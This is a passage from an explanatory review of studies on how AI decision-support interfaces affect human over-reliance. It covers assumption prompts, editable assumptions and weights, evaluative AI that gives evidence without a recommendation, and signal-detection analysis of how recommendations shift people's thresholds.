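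### Why a question can feel more useful than it is

People who answered both questions found them more helpful than people who answered either one alone, even though answering both had no measurable benefit over answering one. Ghosh and colleagues also say that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question despite it working less well, but the difference between those ratings was not reliable.

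The researchers also interviewed 12 other people as they worked on three of the tasks, trying each question and the version with no question. Six liked the assumptions question best, four the what-if question and one the version without a question. Seven said the assumptions question best supported critical thinking, and five said the what-if question did. The researchers varied the order, but people reviewed the same two drafts each time, so they already knew the material when they reached the later versions.

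The interviews suggest why people might overrate the less effective what-if question, although these preferences don't show that people generally liked it. Several interviewees thought it made them think more deeply. One said it helped "to see the importance of each plan step", while another found it "more mental work than I expected". People may take this effort as a sign that the question is working, but seeing that a step is important doesn't show whether it is wrong.

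In the app-review task, for example, a participant could sensibly choose the first step, reading and sorting the reviews, as the most critical and explain that the report would be useless without it. That would be a good answer, but it wouldn't help her find the mistake in step 5.

One interviewee had skimmed the draft of the app report and didn't know how to check it until the question about assumptions offered a way to begin. The interviewee went back to a step in the plan to look for assumptions and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information the task hadn't supplied. Another interviewee realised that a plan favoured one stakeholder's view, which the instructions hadn't asked for. Neither found the seeded error, but both moved from a vague impression to a specific criticism.

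Three interviewees named the assumptions question the least useful version, typically because they thought the AI's reasoning was already clear, and one called it "more annoying than helpful". For everyday work, five would keep the assumptions question, three would keep the what-if question, two would keep both and two would keep neither.

Before answering the questions, five of the 12 interviewees had concentrated on the draft and three had used the plan only for reference. To answer either question, people went back to the plan, and often to the source material too. Since this also happened with the what-if question, looking at the plan again can't by itself explain the assumptions group's lower over-reliance.

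### Whether finding assumptions made the difference

Ghosh and colleagues chose the two questions to exercise different skills from psychologist Diane Halpern's framework. Looking for assumptions was meant to involve argument analysis, and imagining a changed step to involve hypothesis testing. They infer that argument analysis is the better skill to encourage when people review plans.

The researchers' own data give little support to the idea that each question exercised the intended skill. When they coded people's descriptions of how the questions had influenced them, they most often found signs of hypothesis testing in the assumptions group and signs of argument analysis in the what-if group, though the difference was not reliable.

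A simpler explanation is that the assumptions question contained hints. GPT-4o had written the suggested answers, and some of them came close to naming the seeded error, whereas the what-if group saw only the steps. For the faulty step in the app-review plan, one option was "Presenting a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive", which described what the draft lacked to any participant who opened that step. In the council task, an option for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", which mentioned the action items that the plan had left out.

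Participants opened several steps on average but had to open only one, so not everyone will have seen the hints. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how people who opened the faulty step compared with those who didn't. Hints are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the people who answered both questions saw the same options and didn't clearly benefit, though the what-if question that followed may have distracted them.

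Ghosh and colleagues describe generating the hints by asking GPT-4o for the assumptions behind each step and a distractor, not for clues to the error. If a model can expose a flaw in a plan this way, an assistant that simply lists its assumptions may help users. But users would then be catching errors with the AI's help, and the benefit would depend on how good the list is.

Many items on these lists were of little use, such as the assumptions that reviews fall into meaningful themes and that direct quotations are more credible than paraphrases, which few people would dispute. One item incorrectly mentioned a 300-word limit for the app report, although the instructions set no limit and the draft ran to more than 500 words. A participant who trusted this item could have told the AI to cut a report that wasn't too long.

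The unequal group sizes are another concern. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the group with no question, 59 in the group with both questions, 50 in the what-if group and 45 in the assumptions group. If the groups started out equal, about a quarter or more of the assumptions group dropped out. If the less patient people left, those who stayed would have looked more careful whatever question they answered. The assumptions question itself may not have made people leave, since hardly anyone seems to have left the group that got both questions.

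Separating these explanations would take a different set of groups. One group would read a list of assumptions without responding, another would select from the same list, and a third would write their own assumptions in an empty box. If people who wrote their own assumptions caught as many errors as those who selected from the list, the benefit would probably come from their own thinking. If those who only read the list did equally well, there would be no need to make users respond.

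The tasks should also include facts that only the user knows. Everyone in this experiment had the same source material as the AI, so they could find the errors by reading carefully. A question about assumptions might be more useful to the tenant deciding whether to move, if she thinks of her own office days when answering.

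## Letting users edit assumptions and trade-offs

Once the tenant notices that the assistant has assumed three office days a week, she can type a correction and wait for a new answer. If she could change the number directly, she would also see how much it affects the answer. Each extra office day per week adds £30 a month to her train fares, so moving saves her £30 a month with three days, saves nothing with four and costs her £30 a month with five. She only needs to know whether she is likely to go in more than four days a week, not her exact schedule for next year.

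Several recent tools let people edit an AI's assumptions and priorities. Editing should make an answer easier to check, but the AI still decides which assumptions to list and usually how to score the options.

### From a goal to a recommendation

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that splits a decision into steps the user can edit. The steps come from the Paul-Elder framework, which teaches critical thinking by dividing reasoning into elements such as purpose, assumptions and implications. In the paper's example, a computer science student who is choosing a field to work in uploads a 290-page report on the future of jobs.

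1. **Goal.** The software restates what Marcus wants. A red icon warns him that the goal is imprecise, and he accepts a suggested rewording that mentions technology roles with leadership and continual learning.
2. **Assumptions.** The software lists what it is assuming, with a switch beside each item.
3. **Evidence.** For each assumption, it finds passages in the report and rates them on a five-level scale from strong support to strong contradiction. Marcus can click through to the passage itself.
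4. **Matrix.** A table scores each career option on each criterion. Marcus gives every criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and the software ranks the options by their weighted totals.
5. **Implications.** The software lists short-, medium- and long-term consequences.
6. **Summary.** It writes a recommendation with reasons, trade-offs and links to the evidence.

Marcus can edit the content at each step, and the software writes the next step using only the items that are still switched on. This lets him switch an assumption off and see whether the later steps change. He could read an ordinary reasoning trace but not change it, and it might not describe how the model reached its answer.

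Even this is an imperfect test of what an assumption contributes. Language models can produce different text from the same input, so a change in the output may be due to chance. A model may also keep relying on an assumption after it is removed from the instructions. For example, it could still rank careers as if Marcus had time to retrain after that assumption is deleted from the list.

### Assumptions that start switched off

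By default, Criticality switches off any assumption that the report contradicts or doesn't support well enough, and shows it in faint type. It moves well-supported assumptions to the top of the list. Chang and colleagues want to keep unsupported claims out of the later steps, which is sensible for claims about the world, such as that demand for data analysts is growing.

Switching off an assumption because a source contradicts it is less sensible when the assumption is about the user. In the example, the user is Marcus and the source is a report on the world's employers, which contains nothing about him. The software switches off an assumption about how quickly someone can master technical skills because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. Marcus looks at the chart, decides that his own situation matters more, and switches the assumption back on.

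Marcus, an invented user, checks things, but real users often leave default settings alone and can easily skip a faint item at the bottom of a list. No report on the rental market will confirm how often the tenant goes to her office, so a tool with these defaults might hide the assumption she most needs to examine. It would probably be safer to ask her about her circumstances and use the document only for claims it could confirm or refute.

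Switching off an assumption removes it but doesn't tell the software to assume the opposite. If the tenant switches off "three office days", the software loses that figure and has no reason to use five. The model may then fill the gap with a guess that she can't see.

### Moving the weights

The matrix handles trade-offs with simple arithmetic. Suppose a manager is choosing between two suppliers. A is cheaper and B is faster, and higher scores are better. Each total is

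(cost weight × cost score) + (speed weight × speed score).

| Option | Cost score | Speed score | Total with weights 6 and 4 | Total with weights 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 64 | 56 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 58 | 62 |

Option A scores higher when the manager gives cost a weight of 6 and speed a weight of 4, and B scores higher when she swaps them. A's lead is always three times the difference between the weights, so the options tie when the weights are equal. She only has to decide whether cost matters more to her than speed, not by how much. If she had seen only a recommendation of A, she would not have known that it depended on this judgment.

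But she can't check the scores by moving the weights. If the AI overlooked a delivery charge and A's cost score should be 7, A and B tie at 58 with the original weights. If it should be 6, A loses 52 to 58. A missing criterion can also change the result. If the manager adds reliability with a weight of 5, and A scores 3 on it while B scores 8, B wins 98 to 79.

The scores also don't show how large the differences are. A cost score of 8 against 5 could mean a saving of £500 or £50,000. It makes little sense to say that cost matters more than speed without knowing how much money she would save and how many days she would lose.

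Criticality's scores are harder to interpret because each one combines the user's preferences, an assessment of the reasoning and the evidence in the report. In Marcus's matrix, specialising in AI scores low on how quickly he could learn the skills, and he finds that contradictory data reduced confidence in the score. He can open the score to see its parts, but the total mixes how good an option is with how well the report documents it. Marcus might want to avoid a field that takes too long to learn, but conflicting evidence about a field is a reason to find out more.

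Adjustable weights can also help people justify a choice they have already made. A manager who likes supplier B can raise the weight on speed until B wins, then use the matrix to defend her decision.

### Better rationales, but perhaps not better decisions

Chang and colleagues asked 13 people to each make two decisions based on documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and to write a rationale for each. Raters who did not know which tool was used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. Participants also often preferred Criticality, and they could correct its reasoning along the way instead of waiting for a long answer and then asking for changes.

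Because everyone used both tools, differences in ability between participants matter less than they would with separate groups. But 13 people is a small sample. Criticality also differs from ChatGPT in many ways besides editing, including its evidence links and icons for reasoning quality, so we can't tell from this comparison which features helped.

Chang and colleagues also call the result "higher-quality decisions", although the raters judged written rationales. Participants may have reasoned better, or they may have paraphrased Criticality's summary, which already sets out evidence and trade-offs.

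Neither the ratings nor people's preferences measure how well people resist wrong AI output. A rater who doesn't check the scores in the matrix can find a rationale excellent even if it is built on a false one. Chang and colleagues argue that evidence links help people rely on AI appropriately, but testing this would require deliberately adding errors, such as a false score or a link to a passage that doesn't support the assumption.

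The list of implications might even increase over-reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested AI recommendations that came with predictions of what would happen. In its preliminary results, people overrode fewer of the wrong recommendations when they saw these predictions. Overall accuracy barely differed across the three conditions, ranging from 65.5% to 66.9%.

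*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, a system that displays a model's reasoning as a tree and lets users rewrite or branch its steps before they review the answer. Its evaluation focused on how users perceived the tool. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) proposes an "assumption ledger" that would track claims reused in a conversation and let users endorse or dispute them. This could help in long conversations, where an early assumption may affect a much later answer. Not all of the proposed features are available yet.

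*ArgLLM-App* (2026) makes the effect of an edit easier to trace. Its language model generates arguments for and against a claim, and a formula combines their strengths. Users can change the strength of an argument with a slider or add arguments of their own. Under DF-QuAD, one of the formulas it offers, a claim that starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one opposing argument of strength 0.6 ends up at

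0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6.

If the user thinks the supporting argument deserves only 0.3, the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.35. She knows that her edit caused the change because everything else stayed the same. When a language model rewrites the later steps, as in Criticality, she can't be so sure.

### Critiques beside the AI's criteria

People may not edit an assumption or criterion unless something makes them doubt it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested whether short critiques would help. They asked 24 people to use AI to shortlist either charities that had applied for grants or bad films for a family movie night. The AI suggested five criteria, and participants could edit each one, change its importance or add their own.

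Half the participants also saw a one- or two-sentence critique beside each criterion. The critique of the amount of money a charity had requested, for example, was that a larger grant might not have a greater impact.

Comments from several participants suggest that the critiques made them think. One realised that new charities would not have had time to build a track record. Another changed how much importance to give Rotten Tomatoes scores after reading a critique that explained they come from film critics.

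The overall measures did not show a reliable benefit. People who saw critiques took 155 actions in the software, compared with 152 for those who didn't. Their shortlists also overlapped less with each other. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median overlap for charities was 0.30 with critiques and 0.47 without, and for films it was 0.55 with critiques and 0.77 without. Less overlap might mean that people used more of their own judgment, but the difference could be due to chance. Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small and its measures inadequate.

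But people who saw critiques agreed less strongly that they had considered the possibility that the AI was wrong, averaging 3.08 on a five-point scale compared with 4.08 for the other group (p = 0.039). They also agreed less strongly that they needed to understand the subject or the data. Perhaps, having read the critiques, they felt less need to question the AI themselves. The evidence for these differences is weak, because these were three of 30 questions about reflection, and one or two would probably have differed this much by chance.

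The tasks had no correct shortlist, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance. Some users will probably ignore critiques. One participant was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and participants with relevant expertise could find that a critique only repeated what they knew.

Chang and colleagues interviewed five professionals before building Criticality. None of them wanted this kind of challenge, which they described as "confrontational" and "unhelpfully vague", and four preferred concrete suggestions for what to do next. Criticality therefore offers automatic fixes for problems it finds, which the user can accept with a click. This is convenient, but accepting a fix may take even less thought than reading a critique.

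### A correct comparison that misleads

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a much larger trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT). Its 3,793 participants in Britain and the United States faced several scenarios that tend to produce biased choices. One group had no AI. A second could choose to chat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to send a message, but to a version of the AI that asked questions instead of giving answers.

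One scenario tested the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Participants chose between magazine subscriptions:

- online access for $59
- print and online access for $125
- print only for $125, which half of the participants saw

The print-only subscription is the decoy. It costs the same as the bundle and is clearly worse, but this doesn't show whether the bundle is worth $66 more than online access. Suppose a reader values online access at $80 and the print edition at an extra $20. The online subscription gives her $80 of value for $59, while the bundle gives her $100 of value for $125. She should choose online access whether or not the magazine also sells a print-only subscription.

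BIT measured the decoy's effect by how much it reduced the share of people choosing online access. The figures below follow from BIT's regression estimates.

| Group | Chose online access without the decoy | Chose online access with the decoy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | 10 points |
| AI optional | 83% | 65% | 18 points |
| AI message required | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| AI that asks questions | 81% | 64% | 17 points |

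Requiring people to consult the AI roughly tripled the fall, and BIT's own testing suggests why. Without the decoy, the AI could treat the expensive bundle as a trick to influence the buyer and push people towards online access. When the print-only decoy was included, the AI could correctly explain that this option "pushes people towards" the bundle but still recommend the bundle as "the most logical choice, based on a direct comparison".

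An assistant can state a trade-off accurately and still mislead people by comparing the wrong options. A weighted matrix with fixed scores avoids this problem, because adding a third option can't change the totals of the other two. But if an AI scores the options relative to each other, adding a poor option could make a similar one look better.

BIT's measure isn't a pure test of the decoy effect. In the group without AI, the decoy did not increase the share of people choosing the bundle, so the 10-point fall presumably came from people who chose the decoy itself, the print-only subscription. Uneven dropout is a larger concern. Among attentive participants, 94% of the group without AI finished, compared with 70% of those who had to message the ordinary AI and 65% of those who had to message the one that asked questions. BIT calculates that, under worst-case assumptions about who left, some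 of its results could shrink substantially or reverse.

In three other scenarios, the group that had to consult the ordinary AI showed less bias than the group without AI. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a library was offering a better room for free. Among people without AI, those who had already paid $300 were 29 points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid $30. In the group that had to consult the AI, the difference was only 16 points. The AI gave sound advice in this scenario, recommending the library regardless of how much the club had already spent.

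People's choices seem to have improved when the advice was good and worsened when it was incoherent. Deference would explain this at least as well as better reasoning would. The AI that asked users questions, including about their assumptions, did not reliably reduce any of the four biases, but it did seem to make people more consistent across two moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five.

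### Trade-offs and constraints that software can calculate

A language model may describe a trade-off without calculating it, but planning software can calculate the alternatives it rejects. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) used such software to plan a route that would get a robot through a building quickly while avoiding collisions and private areas. An explanation might show another route that was 5 minutes shorter but had 0.4 more expected collisions, and add that the time saved was not worth the extra risk.

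By rejecting the shorter route, the software treats an extra 0.4 collisions as worse than a 5-minute delay, which implies that one collision is worse than a 12.5-minute delay. A user who thinks a collision is only as bad as a 10-minute delay should prefer the shorter route, because for her the extra risk is equivalent to a 4-minute delay and the route saves 5.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations with 106 people, who judged whether a route was the best available for a given set of preferences. The explanations significantly improved their accuracy and confidence. This is closer to a test of appropriate reliance than the Criticality study, because participants had to separate suitable plans from unsuitable ones. However, the researchers supplied the preferences and the software calculated the consequences of each route, whereas a chatbot could write an equally clear explanation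 with invented figures.

Constraints need different treatment, because a weighted matrix lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. With weights of 4 and 6, the matrix ranks supplier B first because it is faster, even if it costs more than the manager's budget allows. If B is over budget, the software has to remove it before comparing the totals.

Few controlled experiments have tested assistants that state constraints. Some of the closest work is on planning software that explains which goals conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but cooking and the match are both in the evening. The software identifies the smallest sets of goals that can't all be achieved together, in this case cooking and the match.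 It also identifies the smallest sets the user could drop to make a plan possible, in this case either cooking or the match.

The calculation is more useful when there are several conflicts. If shopping also clashed with the match, dropping the match would resolve both conflicts, while keeping it would mean giving up both cooking and shopping. A user who saw only one conflict at a time might give up cooking and then find that shopping still clashed with the match.

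In a study with 66 people, Fouilhé and colleagues compared explanations given through a language-model chat with ones from fixed templates. Both versions explained the conflicts, so the study tested how to present constraints, not whether stating them helps. The researchers cite an earlier study that found such explanations better than none. In a pilot, people without specialist knowledge often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggested questions to the chat.

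In this system, a planner calculates the conflicts and the language model translates between the planner and the user. The model can misread a request such as "never bring kids shopping", and the planner will then correctly apply the wrong constraint. The user may spot the mistake if she sees the constraint written out. An ordinary chatbot may also overlook a constraint or invent one, such as GPT-4o's 300-word limit for the app report. Researchers could deliberately introduce both kinds of error to find out whether people who see a list of constraints check it against what they asked for.

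## Giving evidence without a recommendation

In most of the experiments so far, the AI proposed an answer and the researchers varied what came with it. The AI can instead present evidence for and against each option, without recommending one, and let the user decide. Researchers call this hypothesis-driven support or evaluative AI, because it helps people assess possible answers (hypotheses) rather than giving them one to accept or reject.

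### The argument for withholding the answer

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Their preference is weak evidence of which friend leads to better decisions, and Miller expects that people who use decision-support tools will often choose the approach that takes less work.

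His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Experts use intuition to narrow the options to a few, then look for evidence for and against each.
2. A recommendation with an explanation supports only part of this process. It gives reasons for one option, but usually none against it and none for the alternatives.
3. It also fixes people's attention on that option and takes away their control over which options the AI comments on.
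4. Explanations don't solve the problem, because people often pay them little attention. They still accept bad recommendations and reject good ones.
5. An AI should therefore help people narrow the options, then give evidence for and against any option they want to examine. With no recommendation to accept, they have to judge the options themselves.

In Miller's example, a doctor has to decide which of seven conditions explains a mark on a patient's skin. The software highlights three likely ones. She selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, and sees that the mark's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then do the same for melanoma.

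Some of the evidence for the first premise supports a slightly different design. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An AI could supply that first conclusion, as long as it also supplied the evidence against it. Rudolph's result is a good reason to present the case against a recommendation, but it doesn't show that the AI should withhold the recommendation.

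The fourth premise also counts against the conclusion, since people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller acknowledges this risk but replies that people will pay more attention when they control what they see and when the software follows the way they already think. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a link between using evidence and relying less on the AI, which offers some support. But that study's AI also gave verdicts, and people chose for themselves whether to use the evidence.

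### Evidence can add up to a recommendation

Leaving out the recommendation doesn't necessarily hide it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate how strongly each feature of a case supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(feature if it is false)]

Suppose bleeding is four times as likely with basal cell carcinoma as without it, and itchiness is half as likely. The weights are log 4 = 1.39 and log 0.5 = −0.69, which add up to 0.69, or log 2. Together the two features double the odds. A doctor who started with odds of 1 to 3, a 25% chance, should now put the chance at 40%.

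If every hypothesis starts out equally likely, the one with the highest total is also the model's prediction. A user who adds up the evidence will arrive at the recommendation that the software left out. She can improve on it only by using information the model lacks or by weighing the evidence differently. For example, a dermatologist could ignore dense hair in the image even if it has a large weight in the model. The total is also accurate only if the features are independent. If bleeding and scarring tend to occur together, adding both weights counts some of the same evidence twice.

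Giving people evidence without a recommendation seems to change their decisions. In an experiment on house prices, Le and colleagues found that when people saw evidence for every price range, they agreed with 53% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 74% when they saw a recommendation, but they also rejected more of its correct ones.

In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a newer version of the framework that restores an explicit ranking of the hypotheses, based on the strength of the arguments for and against each. In their simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. They don't regard the ranking as a final decision, and they want users to be able to dispute the evidence and its weights. But when one option ranks first, a hurried user will probably treat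 it as a recommendation. Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option could make people fixate on the most likely one.

### What people lose without a recommendation

The main objection to Miller's proposal is that it withholds useful advice and slows people down. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a user alone is right 70%, the evidence has to raise her accuracy by 20 percentage points before she does as well as someone who copies the AI. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when the stakes are low, time is short or an organisation has to make decisions on a large scale. He intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about.

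In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. They had about two minutes per case to decide which urgent treatments the child needed, such as a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases, the child's details appeared on a screen as a voice read them out. In others, the screen also showed risk estimates and recommendations at the end. Three quarters of the recommendations were right.

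The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with details and recommendations as with no AI (p = 0.01). With details alone they were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, which could be due to chance. This favours the objection, but only weakly, because the two kinds of support did not differ reliably. Neither kind slowed the clinicians down.

The timing of the answers weakens it further. Clinicians often settled on an answer while the voice was still reading and both screens showed only the child's details. These early answers were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% in cases without, so something other than the recommendations probably produced part of the difference. Final answers that clinicians chose later were right 68% of the time with recommendations and 65% without. After seeing a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the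 right one in only 15 of 306 decisions. The experiment also tests Miller's idea only loosely, since a summary of a patient's details doesn't show which diagnosis each detail supports.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested something closer to what Miller proposed. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany saw 20 characteristics, such as age and education, for each of four real people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

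| Support | Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

Evidence on request, the version closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst score, but all the score differences could be due to chance. The time differences were more reliable. All three groups with evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer than people with no AI, with no measurable benefit.

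Of the 91 people who could request evidence, only 57 opened both sides of it every time. Miller had anticipated this problem. When the 91 later described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. Perhaps they let the AI do some of the weighing, but people who talk about the AI's evidence also have less reason to list the facts behind it.

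Each person made only four estimates, and the AI's own score of 0.178 was not much better than that of people working alone, so no form of support had much room to stand out. Kornowicz also tested laypeople guessing strangers' incomes, whereas Miller had in mind experts who are accountable for their decisions.

### Two judges with different thresholds

Average accuracy can also stay the same while people start making different mistakes. Researchers can measure this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their willingness to say yes.

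Suppose two judges decide whether fingerprints match. A hit is saying yes to a true match, and a false alarm is saying yes to a false one. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate, then

sensitivity: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *Z*(80%) is 0.84, because 80% of the area under the curve lies below that point, and *Z*(20%) is −0.84.

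| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Judge B | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The theory assumes that each pair of prints gives the judge an impression of similarity, and that she says yes when the impression is strong enough. True matches look more similar than non-matches by *d′* standard deviations on average, but the two groups overlap. The criterion *c* is her threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Judge B is almost as good as judge A at telling matches from non-matches, but she needs less evidence to say yes, and she wrongly declares a match 70% more often. If half the pairs match, A is right 80% of the time and B 78%, so a study that measured only accuracy would barely detect the difference between them.

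### How recommendations moved the threshold

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence. Their 290 British participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a particular theme connected some of them. The sets contained red herrings, words that seemed to fit a theme but didn't. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback, then ten without. The AI's outputs, which GPT-4 had produced in advance, were right 70% of the time.

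One group had no AI, and a second saw a plain recommendation. A third saw a recommendation and an explanation with signs of the AI's uncertainty. A fourth saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations of the words. The last group explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The table shows how far each group's threshold for saying a theme was present was from that of the group with no AI. A negative number means that people needed less evidence.

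| Support | Difference in *c* | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation and other interpretations | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Evidence only | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ reliably between the groups. Recommendations lowered people's thresholds, most of all when they came with explanations. Letting people explore other interpretations didn't cancel the effect of a recommendation. People who got plain or explained recommendations also lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while people who got no AI help or only evidence did not.

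The evidence-only group's threshold was closest to that of people with no AI, but the experiment doesn't establish that evidence leaves the threshold unchanged. With a standard error of 0.06, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the estimate for a plain recommendation. This group also took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for the group with plain recommendations. That adds six and a half minutes over 20 puzzles, with no reliable gain in accuracy. However, the evidence-only group's sensitivity improved the most between the two halves, which might matter to someone who has to do the same task for years.

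Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. The evidence for this is weak, because the participants were laypeople, some of whom knew more about the task than others. Those who knew more had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold. This doesn't show whether recommendations moved their thresholds as far as everyone else's.

### Is a lower threshold a bias?

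In signal detection theory, "bias" is a technical term for any threshold other than zero. Benk and Miller use it more critically, for a hidden distortion that weakens people's ability to catch an AI's mistakes. But whether a lower threshold is worse depends on how common true cases are and how much each kind of mistake costs. For a person with sensitivity *d′*, the best threshold is

*c* = (1 ÷ *d′*) × ln [(share of false cases × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share of true cases × cost of a miss)]

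If half the cases are true and both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 0, which is the one judge A uses. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about −0.41, so judge B's threshold is almost exactly right and judge A's is too strict.

The base rate matters just as much. Suppose the two judges screen 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. Judge A misses 20 cases and raises 180 false alarms, while judge B misses 10 and raises 306. B is the better choice only if missing a case is more than 12.6 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true for a treatable cancer when the next step is a cheap blood test. The same weighting would be hard to defend for the forensic analysts in Benk and Miller's opening example, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person.

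In the word puzzles, the recommendations may have moved people in the right direction. In Benk and Miller's analysis, people working alone had a threshold of 1.16, which is very strict. If a theme was present in about half the puzzles and missing a true theme was as bad as accepting a false one, the best threshold was 0, and every group with a recommendation was closer to it. Explained recommendations lowered the threshold to 0.82. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, that change would mean finding 37% of the true themes instead of 25% and accepting 9% of the false ones instead of 5%.

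The shift also doesn't prove that people became less demanding. A recommendation from an AI that is right 70% of the time is itself evidence, so someone who takes it into account will need less support from the words before answering yes, even if she is as hard to convince as before. Comparing people's thresholds after the AI answered yes with those after it answered no would help to separate these explanations. If people were more willing to see a theme even after the AI answered no, the case for a harmful bias would be much stronger.

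The measure is still useful because it shows which mistakes an interface makes more likely. A hospital and a police force could see the same shift in mistakes and reasonably make opposite decisions about the software.

### Two candidate answers

One possible compromise is to show people several of the AI's best answers without recommending one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The questions ranged from reading comprehension and science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI.

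One group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group of 59, the model split each question into about nine subtasks, people answered the ones the model was uncertain about, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows accuracy on 122 questions, grouped by whether the model's most common answer over 20 attempts was right.

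| Support | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two candidates helped a lot when the model was right (p = 0.006), but the small gain when it was wrong could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues see this as over-reliance.

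The 61% overstates how often people adopted a wrong answer, because one of the two answers on the screen was sometimes right even though the model's most common answer was wrong. People who adopted a suggestion were correct 22.0% of the time, so people adopted a wrong answer in about 48% of these cases. Those who rejected the suggestions were correct only slightly more often, 28.9% of the time.

Following the model was also reasonable on such hard questions, since it got 37.7% of all 122 questions right and people without suggestions got 28.4%. People with two candidate answers got 38.3%, which was better than people without suggestions but about what they would have scored by copying the model's usual answer every time.

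Showing people two candidate answers without recommending either is still a judgment about the question, because it implies that the model rated every other answer less likely. If both candidates are wrong, anyone who picks between them will be wrong, however carefully they compare them. On 15 of a wider set of 191 questions, most people without suggestions were right, but most people who saw two wrong candidates were not. On 24 others, seeing a correct candidate helped the majority reach the right answer.

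Xu and colleagues also suspect that people fixed on the first suggestion, because on some logic and science questions where people missed a correct suggestion, it had often appeared second. The explanations gave reasons for each suggestion but no evidence against it, so they resembled two recommendations from Miller's Bluster more than a conversation with his Prudence. But Miller's skin-cancer software would share the first weakness, because it highlights only three of seven diagnoses. If the right one is among the other four, the doctor has to think of looking for it herself.

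### Splitting the question into subtasks

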